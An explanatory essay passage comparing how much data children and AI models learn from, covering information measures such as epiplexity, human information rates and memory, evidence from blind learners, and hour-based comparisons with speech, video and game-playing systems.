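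Processing data can also increase its V-information, but not its Shannon information. Decoding a message, for example, adds no Shannon information but makes the message far more useful to a reader. The same may happen in vision. The signal carries far fewer bits by the time it gets from the retina to the visual cortex, but it could be easier to learn from.

V-information depends on the investigator choosing something to predict, such as the name of an object. Epiplexity, the measure that Finzi and colleagues propose, avoids this choice by asking how much structure a learner would have to store in order to describe the data well. Take all the programs P that can run within a time limit T, and find the one that minimises

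|P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and the other term is the average number of bits needed to record the data X with its help. The length of the winning program is the epiplexity of the data. The remaining bits, which the program could not predict, are the time-bounded entropy.

All four toy sources have low epiplexity because the best program for each within the time limit is short. For coin tosses and the generator's output, that program treats every digit as equally likely. For the alternating digits it is a short rule, and for the digits that usually repeat it is a short rule with one probability. Redundancy and noise both score low, as they should on a measure of learnable material. A high score requires structure that takes a long program to capture.

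### What researchers have measured

Nobody can search through every program, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. In the simpler of their two methods, they take the loss on each new piece of data during training, subtract the finished model's loss on the same piece, and add up the differences. Suppose a model's loss falls steadily from 10 bits a token to 3 over a million tokens. The area between the loss curve and the final loss is a triangle, half of 7 × 10^6, so the estimate is 3.5 million bits. The estimate is zero for static because the loss never falls, and small for a simple pattern because the loss falls at once.

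One test of the idea used rows of black and white cells that change according to fixed rules. One rule produced a repeating pattern, which models learned almost immediately. Another produced output that models could not learn to predict at all. A third produced moving shapes that collided in regular ways, and the models kept improving as training continued. Only the third had high epiplexity, although all three rules are about equally short.

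The researchers then compared five billion tokens each of web text, chess games and small greyscale pictures. The pictures had the most total information but the least epiplexity, because more than 99 percent of their information was unpredictable, mostly the exact values of pixels. Text had the most epiplexity, but this was still a tiny part of its total information.

They also used the loss formula to estimate epiplexity for larger datasets. Text again had the highest. Video had less than images of the same resolution, probably because successive frames are so similar. Turning images into coarser tokens raised their epiplexity considerably because, according to the researchers, the model could concentrate on larger structures. That increase fits LeCun's case for JEPA, since throwing away detail left more for the model to learn. The high score for text fits Fridman's objection.

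With unlimited computing power, the formula reduces to

epiplexity = β/(1 − β) × D₀^β × D^(1−β).

It gives about 1.3 × 10^11 bytes for the reference corpus, little more than a thousandth of the corpus's size on disk. For the child's four years, counted in the coarse video tokens, it gives about 7 × 10^8 bytes, 170 times less than for the corpus. The child's figure is more an illustration than an estimate, because the video constants describe collections of clips reduced to very coarse pictures. A child's view of the same few rooms may contain less structure than those clips, or it may contain more because the child chooses where to look.

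For text, 1 − β is 0.715, so the formula gives a corpus a million times as large only about 20,000 times the epiplexity. The exponent from Frank's models of speech to children gives about 12,000 times. If the formula holds for amounts as small as a child's, the child's deficit is much smaller in learnable structure than in words, because later text increasingly repeats the structure of earlier text.

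Finzi and colleagues found that the order of the data also matters. They wrote out the same chess games in two ways, with the final board position either after the moves or before them. Putting the board first made the games harder to predict but raised their epiplexity. Models trained on that version later judged who was winning more accurately, and solved chess puzzles about as well as models trained on the other version. The byte count would be the same for both versions. The researchers stress, however, that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that the structure is relevant to any particular task. Text could have the highest epiplexity of any kind of data and still lack what a child learns by handling a cup.

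So far, the other two measures are less useful for comparing children and models. The main results on predictive information are mathematical. Xu and colleagues tested V-information on artificial data, measurements of 20 genes, datasets used to study fairness, and simple videos of two moving digits. The videos come closest to what a child sees. The further apart two frames were, the less usable information one provided about the other, and the researchers used this to recover the correct order of all 20 frames. When the digits moved deterministically, Shannon's measure was the same for every pair of frames, but the researchers could still use V-information to order frames that were close together.

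None of these works measures a child's input. Researchers could apply epiplexity to head-camera video by training a model on it and recording how the loss falls. The simpler estimate requires little more than that, but it is usually several times higher than the stricter one, which takes two to ten times as long to compute. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out that neither method can score each small batch of data during training with little computation. Both are therefore better suited to comparing whole datasets than to finding the most instructive minutes in a child's day.

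The result would also be specific to the model. Epiplexity depends on the observer's computing power, and nobody knows what limit would correspond to a four-year-old's brain. The same view may contain structure that a child can learn but that is effectively noise for the model, or the reverse.

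## Checking the byte count against what people take in and keep

People act on and remember far less information than their eyes deliver, which gives a way to check the byte count. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, compare about 10^9 bits a second at the light-sensitive cells of one eye with about 10 bits a second in a person's behaviour. At 10 bits a second, the reference child would have used 72 megabytes in four years. The usual estimate for the optic nerves over the same period is 1.6 million times as large.

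The child's total of 72 megabytes is slightly less than the space needed to store the words the child has heard as text. The 10 bits exclude whatever is predictable, so the total should be compared with compressed text. A good language model can compress the reference corpus to about 9.1 × 10^12 bytes. That is still nearly 130,000 times the child's total, so by this count too, the child learns from very little data.

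### How the lower rate is calculated

Zheng and Meister gathered timed performances from laboratory studies, competitions and record books instead of running new experiments. For each performance, they worked out how many different results the person could have produced in the time. Each doubling of the number of equally likely results adds one bit.

An advanced typist copying a manuscript types 120 words a minute, or two a second. With five characters to a word and about one bit to a character, the rate is

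2 × 5 × 1 = 10 bits a second.

The value of one bit per character comes from Shannon's work on the predictability of English. Typists rely on that predictability and slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister explains that a typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, and picking one of them takes about 10 bits. How hard the typist hits the keys doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text. A comfortable pace for a talk is 160 words a minute, which gives 13 bits a second.

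Slow finger movements might explain such low rates, so Zheng and Meister also looked at feats that require only looking and remembering. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2^65 arrangements, and one record holder studied it for 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits a second. The order of a shuffled deck of cards contains 226 bits, and a memory champion learned it in 12.74 seconds, or about 18 bits a second. Another memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, or about 5 bits a second.

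The figure of ten bits a second is a rounded summary of a wide range of estimates. Zheng and Meister's list runs from about 5 bits a second for simple choices in a laboratory to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects. Speech is listed at both 13 and 39, probably because the two calculations remove different amounts of the language's predictability. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016), in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, put the capacity to select and prioritise information at only 3 to 4 bits a second. The rate may also vary. Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, separated the predictable part of people's tracking from the part that corrected errors, and found that the error-correcting part carried more information when the task was harder.

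These differences are tiny compared with a factor of a million, but they suggest that 72 megabytes is a high estimate of what a small child used deliberately, since many of the figures come from experts working at full speed. In a sample of 168,000 volunteers, the average typing speed was 51 words a minute (The New York Times, 2024), which would be about 4 bits a second.

The rate at the senses is also a capacity. One eye has 6 million cones, the cells that respond to colour, and each can transmit about 270 bits a second, for a total of 1.6 × 10^9 bits a second. Zheng and Meister put the optic nerve's capacity at 10^8 bits a second or less, assuming stimulation strong enough to make each of a million fibres fire 50 times a second, at two bits a spike. That is 12.5 bytes a second per fibre, close to the ten that LeCun used to assume. Koch and colleagues found only about one when they showed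 films to guinea pig retinas.

### What ten bits a second leaves out

Standing still requires constant small corrections based on signals from the inner ear, the muscles and the soles of the feet, but a count of keystrokes includes none of those signals. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times that he accepted the low figure for conscious tasks and memories, but that including the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give "a vastly higher bit rate." He and Andrew Pruszynski later published a critique, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*, in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2025.

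*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) uses the Rubik's cube to explain the omission. A skilled solver makes only a few choices a second, such as which face to turn next. To make each turn, the solver also places the fingers, steadies the grip, coordinates muscles and corrects by touch, but the calculation counts only the choice. Similarly, a few words in conversation can call up much that both speakers already know, so a small number of transmitted bits can produce a rich understanding. Jiang also leaves open whether the brain has a faster internal stream of plans or meanings that never shows up in behaviour.

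The omitted signals matter a great deal for a small child. A one-year-old learning to walk, for example, spends months learning from the kind of information that Sauerbrei says is missing.

Zheng and Meister argue that people who feel they see far more than 10 bits a second are largely under an illusion. People rarely notice how blurred the edges of their view are, because they can look wherever they want detail. As a test, Zheng and Meister suggest asking dinner guests to close their eyes and describe the scene in front of them.

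Meister also told Neith, in *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought*, that the brain could in principle take in much more unconsciously, but that "we just haven't seen any evidence for it." He would like to find a case in which someone demonstrably learned or responded much faster than expected through unconscious processing. That is a reasonable demand of someone who claims that people store hidden photographs of everything they see, but it is a weaker answer to Sauerbrei, because walking is an observable behaviour that people control largely without thinking about it. Even Anthony Zador, an outside neuroscientist who praised the work, described it to Scientific American as a speed limit on "our conscious thoughts."

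### Learning from input that never guides an action

Even a perfect measurement of behaviour would not give the rate of learning. If an examiner gives a language model multiple-choice questions with four options, each answer carries at most two bits, however many trillions of tokens the model trained on. The format limits how quickly the examiner can find out what the model knows, but it had no effect on how quickly the model learned it. Similarly, a child watching rain run down a window may not be choosing anything, but their visual system may still be adjusting to how water moves.

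The memory feats come closer to measuring learning, because competitors have to store what they see. But the competitors memorize arbitrary items on purpose and reproduce them exactly. Much of a child's learning is gradual and produces skills the child can't describe. The French infants who preferred frequent false words to rare ones, for example, had picked up those sound sequences from ordinary speech, without any task.

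Zheng and Meister consider one form of this argument, that the visual system learns from millions of images which never become conscious memories. Their example is an experiment in which researchers raised kittens among vertical stripes, which partly reorganised the visual cortex. Because the kittens could tilt their heads, the stripes appeared at angles of up to about 20 degrees either side of vertical, a range of 40 degrees instead of the usual 180. If a kitten's brain adapted completely, it gained

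log₂(180/40) ≈ 2 bits.

They argue that other visual statistics, such as the mix of colours, are also worth only a few bits each. These statistics are much the same everywhere in a scene, so the brain does not have to learn them separately for each part of the visual field. The retina has many millions of neurons but only about 100 types, and cells of each type repeat across it.

The calculation is sound for the angle of stripes, but it is hard to extend to everything a visual system learns. It assumes that the kitten already has cells for detecting edges and only has to learn which angles are common. Learning to recognise cups, faces and dogs requires much more than a few overall statistics. Zheng and Meister cite as a parallel image-recognition networks, which also repeat one set of detectors across the whole picture. Yet VGG-19, one of the networks in the comparison with children, has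 about 20 million parameters in its repeated detectors alone. That figure isn't a count of the bits learned, but it is hard to see how a few bits could set so many parameters.

The rate of unconscious learning is therefore unknown. It could be higher than the 10 bits a second, and it could be lower than the optic nerve's total.

### How much people and models retain

Memory gives another possible check, because whatever a person has learned must leave some trace. Estimates of the trace's size differ enormously, depending on whether they measure how much the brain can hold, how much could have entered it, or how much people can show they know.

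Zheng and Meister first estimate the brain's capacity. The brain has about 10^14 synapses, the connections between neurons, and the strength of each can store an estimated 5 bits, which gives roughly 50 terabytes. They then calculate how much information could have entered the brain. Someone who took in 10 bits a second day and night for 100 years would acquire about 3 × 10^10 bits, or just under 4 gigabytes. The genome could add at most 0.8 gigabytes, even if each of its 3 billion bases separately controlled some part of the brain's wiring. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* takes the gap between the combined total and 50 terabytes to mean that the brain has room for massive redundancy.

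The 4-gigabyte figure is calculated by assuming a low rate of intake, so it can't independently support that rate. If people also store what they learn unconsciously, the limit no longer holds.

The psychologist Thomas Landauer instead estimated memory from tests. His 1986 paper, *How Much Do People Remember?*, used experiments in which people read text or looked at pictures and later answered questions about them. Their advantage over people who had not seen the material can be converted to bits. The results implied that people keep roughly one or two bits for each second of study. Landauer extended such rates over a lifetime, allowed for forgetting, and got around 10^9 bits, or 125 megabytes. This method measures only what the tests can detect, so it would miss skills such as riding a bicycle.

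Francis Mollica and Steven Piantadosi estimated only what an English speaker has to know about the language. Their 2019 paper, *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, divides that knowledge into the sounds, the forms of about 40,000 words, their meanings, how often each word occurs, and the grammar. For each part, they compared a learner's uncertainty before and after learning it. If a learner begins with 1,024 equally likely possibilities and ends with one, the gain is 10 bits.

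Meanings account for about 12 million of the roughly 12.5 million bits in total. Grammar contributes only about 700 bits in the best estimate, although that depends on how many possible grammars the child is assumed to choose among. The figure for meanings is also uncertain, because nobody knows how the brain represents them. Spread evenly over 18 years, the total is about 1,900 bits a day, which a person taking in 10 bits a second would reach in a little over three minutes.

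Language models allow more direct measurements, because an experimenter can control all of their training data. For *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3* (2024), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on biographies of invented people. They knew exactly how many facts the biographies contained, so they could use each model's recall to calculate how many bits it had stored. They report about two bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, and about one bit when it appeared 100 times.

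In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), John Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings. A model can't use one random string to predict another, so any improvement in predicting its training strings must come from memorising them. The amount memorised stopped growing at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

| Estimate | What it measures | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 synapses at 5 bits each | Capacity of the brain | about 5 × 10^13 |
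| 10 bits a second for 100 years, without sleep | Most that could enter by that route | just under 4 × 10^9 |
| Landauer | What tests of memory can detect | 1.25 × 10^8 |
| Mollica and Piantadosi | Knowledge of English | 1.5 × 10^6 |
| Model with 1.6 trillion parameters, at 2 to 3.6 bits each | Capacity of the model | 4 × 10^11 to 7.2 × 10^11 |

The last row applies results from much smaller models to one the size of DeepSeek's larger V4. If those results hold at that size, the model can store 4 to 8 percent of the compressed reference corpus. That is also thousands of times Landauer's estimate for a person, but this compares the model's capacity with a person's performance on tests. The model's capacity is about a hundredth of that of the brain's synapses.

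None of these figures can replace a count of training data, because they measure what a learner stored, not the data it learned from. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, training models on the same facts ten times as often doubled how much they stored per parameter. A better learner may even store less. One child might memorise "walked," "jumped" and "played" separately, while another who hears the same words learns to add "-ed" and needs to remember only the exceptions.

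People may also need to take in more information than they keep. A child, for example, may have to see several cups fall to learn one short fact about them.

### What blind and deafblind people learn

Blind people provide a more direct test of whether the bytes matter, because they learn without sight, which supplies most of the bytes. Their language is very similar to that of sighted people, even when they talk about seeing.

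In *Language and Experience* (1985), Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied children including Kelli, who had been blind from early infancy. When told to "look up" at about age three, Kelli reached upwards with her hands, while sighted children of that age tilted their heads back even when blindfolded. For her own actions, she took "look" to mean exploring by hand, and she distinguished it from "touch," which could mean a simple tap. She also understood that other people look with their eyes, so she had learned more than a tactile substitute for the usual meaning.

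Adults who were born blind make finer distinctions among verbs about sight and light. In *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye* (2019), Marina Bedny and colleagues asked blind and sighted people to judge how similar the two verbs in a pair were in meaning. Both groups distinguished brief looks from long ones, as in "glance" and "stare," and steady light from flickering light, as in "glow" and "sparkle."

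In *The role of vision in the acquisition of words*, Erin Campbell and colleagues found that blind toddlers' vocabularies were on average about half a year behind those of sighted toddlers, with wide variation between children. The blind toddlers' words were much like those of sighted children with vocabularies of the same size. Vision may therefore speed up word learning without being necessary for it, though some of the delay could have other causes, such as prematurity.

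The evidence from deafblind people is harder to interpret. Helen Keller learned English from words spelled into her hand, earned a university degree and wrote several books. But she had seen and heard normally until she was 19 months old, so her success can't show what someone could achieve without ever having had either sense. Few people are deafblind from birth, and many of them have other disabilities or little access to a language they can feel, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of lacking sight and hearing on their language.

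Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, cites blind and deafblind people to argue against explaining human intelligence by the abundance of sensory data. He recalls, but says he did not check, that more than 99 percent of the sensory data reaching the brain is visual. Yet blind and deafblind people are about as intelligent and capable as anyone else, except at tasks that depend directly on the missing sense. Any chart comparing human sensory data with the training data of language models should therefore include data for blind and deafblind people.

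Blind children still receive data through touch and hearing. The 1980s estimates that Xie and Alanwar reproduce put vision's share of sensory data at 89 percent, not 99, so a blind child would receive about 8.6 × 10^12 bytes by the age of four. This is a large amount of data about objects, movement and other people, but it is a ninth of what a sighted child would receive and less than a tenth of the reference corpus.

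If the number of bytes explained human intelligence, losing eight ninths of them should noticeably impair it. Cutting the training text of Frank's small language models by that much roughly doubled their avoidable error. If children instead have so much data that losing most of it does little harm, the extra bytes explain very little about sighted children's abilities either. Defenders of the byte count would have a stronger argument if they claimed only that every child needs some direct experience of the physical world, regardless of the number of bytes. The evidence from blind people is consistent with that claim.

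Another reply is that blind children learn from people who can see. When a parent says that the cup is on the edge of the table, the parent has already reduced a huge visual signal to a short message. Zheng and Meister suggest that a computer should do the same for blind people by describing the scene aloud, instead of an implant sending camera signals into the eye. They report that patients with retinal implants all remain legally blind, and argue that human behaviour uses so few bits from a scene that speech can carry the ones that matter.

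This reply explains how blind people could know so much about a visual world, but it also counts against measuring experience in bytes. The words a child hears by age four take up about 10^8 bytes as text. If a small part of that text can make up for much of the roughly 10^14 bytes a blind child doesn't receive through the optic nerves, then a byte of language contributes far more than a byte from the eye, at least to the knowledge in question.

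Blind people also infer things that sighted people haven't told them. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019), Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny found that blind people agreed with sighted people less about animals' colour than about their shape, size or texture. Colours are easy to name, so blind people should know them especially well if they learn how animals look mainly from descriptions. The researchers concluded that blind people instead infer much of an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. For example, someone who knows that a creature is a bird can infer that it has feathers without being told.

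These findings weaken the claim that a learner needs the optic nerve's 10^14 bytes to understand the world, but they don't show that text alone would be enough. Kelli could pick up a cup, feel its weight and hear it hit the floor, and she learned the word from people who were in the room with her.

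## Counting hours of experience

Kelli's years of handling cups and talking with the people around her are hard to count in bytes but easy to count in hours. An investigator can measure a child's waking life, a speech recording, a video collection and a computer game in hours without estimating how many bits any of them contains. Changing the unit can also change whether a child's experience looks large or small. On his 2024 slide, LeCun equates a four-year-old's 16,000 waking hours with 30 minutes of uploads to YouTube, but he also estimates that, in bytes, the child has received 50 times as much data as a language model.

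### What an hour leaves out

A child may see and hear much more in an hour at a noisy birthday party than in an hour of sitting behind a car seat. At 150 words a minute, the reference child's 1.9 × 10^7 words would fill only 2,100 of the 16,000 hours awake, or 13 percent. Speech collections contain much less silence than a child's day, so a fair comparison with recorded speech starts from about 2,100 hours.

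A count of hours also leaves out whether the learner acted or only watched. In *Movement-Produced Stimulation in the Development of Visually Guided Behavior* (1963), Richard Held and Alan Hein kept kittens in the dark except for a few hours a day, when they placed them in pairs inside a striped drum. One kitten walked around, and its movements were transferred through arms and chains to a small carriage that carried the other along a matching path. Both kittens had nearly the same view for the same number of hours. The walkers learned to stretch out their paws as a surface came near and to avoid an apparent drop, while the passengers did not. After two days of moving freely in a lit room, the passengers behaved normally too. They may have paid less attention in the carriage, but either way the two groups learned different amounts from equal hours of seeing.

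The psychologist Caroline Rowland and her colleagues argue that this kind of activity plays a large part in how children learn language. *Brains over Bots* (2025), a Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics press release about their work, describes children who crawl towards toys, explore them with their hands and mouths, and point at what interests them. Children keep creating new opportunities to learn this way, whereas a language model learns mainly from written text it did not seek out.

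### Turning text into years

Text has no duration of its own, so anyone who converts it into years has to choose a pace:

years = words ÷ (words a day × 365).

LeCun assumed in 2024 that a person reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day, or 120,000 words a day. At that rate, his corpus of 10^13 tokens, or 7.5 × 10^12 words, would take 171,000 years to read, which he gives as 170,000.

In *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2026) instead used the pace at which children hear language. They tested eight models on points of grammar and listed each model's training data next to the equivalent amount of human experience. They give 821,250 years for the largest model, which trained on about nine trillion tokens. They assumed that a child hears 30,000 words a day, a figure from Hart and Risley, and treated a token as roughly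 a word.

Their result is 4.8 times LeCun's. Their slower pace accounts for a factor of 4, and the larger number they divided accounts for the other 1.2. LeCun's corpus was larger, at 10 trillion tokens to their 9 trillion, but he divided a smaller number because he first converted tokens to words.

The table repeats these calculations and then applies each pace to the reference corpus.

| Published figure (years) | Text | Words a day | Years by calculation | Years for the reference corpus |
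|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun, 2024: 170,000 | 7.5 × 10^12 words | 120,000, read | 171,000 | 514,000 |
| LeCun's 2025 slide: 450,000 | 3 × 10^13 tokens, taken as words | 180,000, read | 457,000 | 342,000 |
| Ziv and colleagues: 821,250 | 9 × 10^12 tokens, taken as words | 30,000, heard | 822,000 | 2.05 million |

At the reference child's 13,000 words a day, the reference corpus would last 4.7 million years, so the choice of pace alone can change the answer by a factor of nearly 14.

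LeCun's figure of 450,000 years is too long for the number of words on his 2025 slide, but it fits if he used the number of tokens instead. The Decoder reports "half a million years" for 30 trillion words without giving a reading pace. Reading 250 words a minute for twelve hours a day would again take 457,000 years, while eight hours a day would take 685,000. The Next Web reports LeCun's estimate that reading 10^14 bytes of text would take about 400,000 years, which would fit a reading day of about ten hours.

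According to the press release from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, a person who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years, but the release does not include the inputs to this calculation. It may have used GPT-3, whose training data Frank (2023) put at 5 × 10^11 tokens. Spread over 92,000 years, that is 5.4 million tokens a year. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) gives children's exposure as 2 to 7 million words a year, so 92,000 years would be a plausible estimate of how long a child would take to hear GPT-3's training text.

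The pace matters more for small models, because researchers choose the amount of training data to match what a person encounters. Ziv and colleagues equate the 100 million words of the larger BabyLM training set with nine years of experience. At 2 to 7 million words a year, the same text would take 14 to 50 years. Researchers could therefore describe the same model as having the experience of a child or of a middle-aged adult, depending on the pace they assume.

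For large models, converting the word count into years makes it easier to picture but adds no evidence, since the conversion only divides the count by a constant. It can also mislead by replacing the child with an imaginary full-time reader. LeCun's reader reads 44 million words a year, as many as the reference child hears in nine years.

### Speech, video and games by the hour

Recordings and games have durations, so a comparison can use hours for both humans and machines without assuming a pace. Roger Moore made such a comparison for speech in *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems and Human Listeners* (2003). He extrapolated from how speech recognisers' errors fell as their training data grew. He estimated that they would need between several hundred thousand and about ten million hours of speech to reach human accuracy, more than anyone hears in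 several lifetimes.

Developers have since reached those amounts. In 2022, OpenAI trained the first version of Whisper on 680,000 hours of transcribed recordings, of which about 438,000 were English speech with English transcripts. OpenAI reported that the model approached human accuracy and robustness. Google's 2023 Universal Speech Model learned from 12 million hours of untranscribed speech in more than 300 languages. These totals are about 320 and 5,700 times the reference child's 2,100 hours.

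Whisper's result falls near the low end of Moore's range, but it is not a clean test of his extrapolation because recognisers had changed completely in the meantime. The comparison with the child is also uneven, because Whisper received a transcript with every recording, while the child could see who was speaking and what they were talking about. Even so, the gap is a factor of a few hundred, far smaller than the factor of a million for text. This is partly because recorded speech is scarcer than text, so developers had less to use.

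Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025), a successor to the V-JEPA system that LeCun described, trained on more than a million hours of internet video, over 60 times the reference child's waking hours. The hours differ in content, because the clips show far more places than the few rooms where the child spent much of the time. The model also could only watch the video, not act in it.

Games allow the closest comparison because a person and a program can play the same game for the same length of time. In 2015, DeepMind published a program called DQN that learned to play 49 Atari video games from the screen. It had about 38 days of continuous play on each game, while the professional tester whose scores served as the human standard had practised each one for about two hours.

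Researchers later set a limit of 100,000 decisions a game to encourage more efficient learning. Each decision holds for four frames, and the games run at 60 frames a second, so the limit works out to

100,000 × 4 ÷ 60 = 6,667 seconds,

or 1.85 hours. That is a five-hundredth of DQN's playing time and almost exactly the tester's. Under this limit, Shengjie Wang and colleagues' *EfficientZero V2* (2024) reports a median score of 1.29 over 26 games, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is the tester's score. The program beat the tester in 15 of the 26. In Private Eye, a detective game in which the player has to search many screens for clues, it scored 100 points to the tester's nearly 70,000. So with equal hours, the program did better in most of the games and hopelessly in some, generally those that require long exploration before any reward.

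AlphaStar, which DeepMind built to play the strategy game StarCraft II, is at the other extreme. It first learned to imitate people from 971,000 recorded games, or about 18 years of play at ten minutes a game. Then 12 versions of the program trained in a league for 44 days by playing against one another and against earlier copies of themselves. Each learned from about 50,000 decisions a second. It apparently used each decision twice, which leaves 25,000 new ones, and an average of 0.369 seconds of game time passed between decisions. The total for the league is

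12 × 25,000 × 0.369 × (44 × 86,400) = 4.2 × 10^11 seconds,

or about 13,300 years. For comparison, a person who has practised for 10,000 hours has played for a little over one year of continuous time.

The same training run lasted 44 days in wall-clock time, and each version played for about 1,100 years on average. DeepMind's earlier figure of up to 200 years for a single program referred to a preliminary version. A figure in hours or years for such a system is therefore hard to interpret unless its author says whether it measures wall-clock time or playing time and how many copies it covers.

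### When the clock starts

LeCun often points out that any 17-year-old can learn to drive in 20 hours of practice, while AI developers still have no car that can drive itself everywhere. But the teenager has already spent 17 years seeing, moving, judging distances and watching other people drive. At 14 waking hours a day, that is about 87,000 hours, more than 4,000 times as long as the driving practice.

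Some AI researchers argued in 2026 that most of the shocking ratios between human and machine training data come from counting only a person's practice at the task and leaving out their earlier experience. The ratios compare an experienced learner with an untrained network, which has to learn to see and to do the task at the same time. On this view, driving lessons are the short final stage of nearly two decades of training. Leaving out earlier training can make a model look efficient too. A trained language model can often pick up an unfamiliar notation from a single example, but it has already read trillions of tokens.

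V-JEPA 2 had a similar history. After training it on more than a million hours of internet video, the developers trained an additional part of it on 62 hours of robot arm recordings. The system could then control arms in laboratories it had not seen before, reaching for objects, picking them up and putting them down. One could report that it learned this from 62 hours or from more than a million.

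In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Rachit Dubey and colleagues measured how much earlier experience helps people with a new task. They made a simple game with ladders, spikes, a key and a door, then made versions that hid some of the familiar clues, for example by replacing objects with plain blocks or disguising which surfaces a player could stand on. People finished the original in under two minutes. They took more than 20 minutes when the main clues about objects were hidden together, and many moved around almost at random. A program that learned by trial and error, tested on a smaller game of the same kind, was largely unaffected by the loss of most of these clues, because it had started with no information about what ladders or keys are for.

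This shows that a player's earlier hours of experience can cut the time they spend on the game itself by a factor of ten. The full effect is probably larger, since even in the hardest version people still knew that objects persist and that pressing a key moves something. However, finishing a small game is very different from learning to drive.

Steven Byrnes accepts that the comparison of driving hours is unfair, but denies that earlier experience explains the gap. He argues that no known general learning program would drive as well as a person after the equivalent of 18 years of exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, followed by 30 hours of driving instruction. If one could, someone would already have built a self-driving car that way, because it would have been far easier than what the car companies have done.

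One reply is that such a program might need a network too large for a car's computer, such as Tesla's Hardware 4, which has 16 gigabytes of memory. A defender of the original argument gave a greatly enlarged version of EfficientZero V2 about a 60 percent chance of learning to drive as well as a person from perhaps two years of varied driving. He also granted that current methods lack some of the ideas needed to learn as people do. Nobody has run Byrnes's experiment, so the absence of such a car is only indirect evidence against the idea that hours of earlier experience are all that current programs lack.

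Starting the count even earlier would include evolution. A single line of descent going back 500 million years covers about 4.4 × 10^12 hours. But animals don't pass on what they learn through their genes. Each life affects the next generation's genes mainly through whether the animal survived and reproduced, so one could instead count a whole lifetime as a single trial. One could also add up the lives of all the animals that competed along the way, though nobody knows how many there were, or count only the result, a human genome of at most 0.8 gigabytes. There is no agreed figure because these methods count different things, and each is defensible.

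### Hours of contact and hours of learning

A learner can keep learning from an hour of experience after it ends. DQN stored its recent decisions in memory, and after every four new ones it learned from 32 drawn at random, so it used each decision eight times on average. It played for 38 days but learned from about ten months of material, counting repeats. Repeated passes over a text likewise multiply a language model's exposures to it.

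EfficientZero V2 gets even more training from each hour of play. It uses its two hours of play to build a model of how the game responds to each action, then uses that model to test moves before making them. As it improves, it also re-examines earlier play to find better moves. The program and the tester both played for two hours, but they may not have learned the same amount, because the program also practiced extensively without the game.

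In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap trained a program, Dreamer 4, to play Minecraft without letting it practise in the real game. Dreamer 4 learned a simulation of Minecraft from about 2,500 hours of recordings of people playing, then practised only inside that simulation. When it later played the real game, it could sometimes find diamonds, which takes a long series of steps. Counting only its own play in the real game, it had zero hours of experience during training.

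Self-play differs from replay because it produces new games instead of reusing old ones. AlphaStar's opponents improved as it did, so it could learn things from later games that it could not learn from earlier ones. Self-play at this speed depends on a simulator that follows the rules exactly and runs as fast as the computers allow, which is how 13,300 years of play fitted into 44 days. Developers can't speed up a conversation between a parent and a child in the same way.

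Whether to count practice without contact with the real environment may depend on the purpose of the count. Byrnes discusses AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games from some 40 million games against itself. Suppose a later version needed only 100 games with the real rules and simulated all the others internally. Byrnes would find that interesting, but he would still consider the 40 million an important fact about how the program learned. A developer who pays for every hour of contact, for instance with a robot that wears out, would care far more about the 100.

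People and animals also seem to practise without contact. In sleeping rats, cells in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, fire again in the same order as when the animal ran through a maze, but roughly twenty times as fast. Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues (2009), in *Selective Suppression of Hippocampal Ripples Impairs Spatial Memory*, interrupted the bursts of activity that accompany this replay. The rats then took longer to learn where in a maze to find food, which suggests that the replay contributes to learning.

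If a child's brain replayed the day at that speed for half an hour a night, it would replay ten hours of experience, almost as much as the reference child's eleven waking hours. Nobody has measured how much replay a child's brain does or how much it contributes to learning, so this example shows only how much a count of waking hours could leave out.

*The Missing Half of Language Learning in Current Developmental Language Models* distinguishes exogenous language input, which comes from outside the learner, from endogenous input, which comes from within. All-day recordings capture what other people say and what the child says aloud, but not the words the child only thinks.

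Byrnes doubts that imagined experience should increase the human total. Someone who plays chess in their head or goes over an old embarrassment is hardly attending to their surroundings, so the imagined experience replaces sensory input instead of adding to it. That is a good reason not to add daydreams to the reference child's 16,000 hours, which already include the time spent daydreaming. It doesn't apply to replay during sleep, because the total excludes sleep.

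## Training models on the amounts a child receives

The amount of data a child and a model have each received doesn't show how well they learn from it, so researchers run matched-input experiments. They give a model roughly the amount or kind of input that a child or an animal gets, measured in one unit, and then test what the model can do. If the model and the child have both had 10 million words, the number of words can't explain any gap in ability between them.

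A success is easier to interpret than a failure. Suppose a model without built-in grammar learns grammar from a child's share of words. Then that many words are enough for at least one learner of that kind, even if children do it differently. If the model fails, it may be a poor learner, or it may have lacked something that words alone don't supply, such as the sight of the cup while a parent says "cup." Matching one unit always leaves other things unmatched:

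- A model trained on text gets no sight, touch or tone of voice.
- Models usually go over the same material several times.
- A child decides where to look, what to pick up and when to ask a question, while most models take a recording as it comes.
- Evolution prepared the child before birth. A model starts from random numbers, but its developers have often settled on its design after many earlier attempts.
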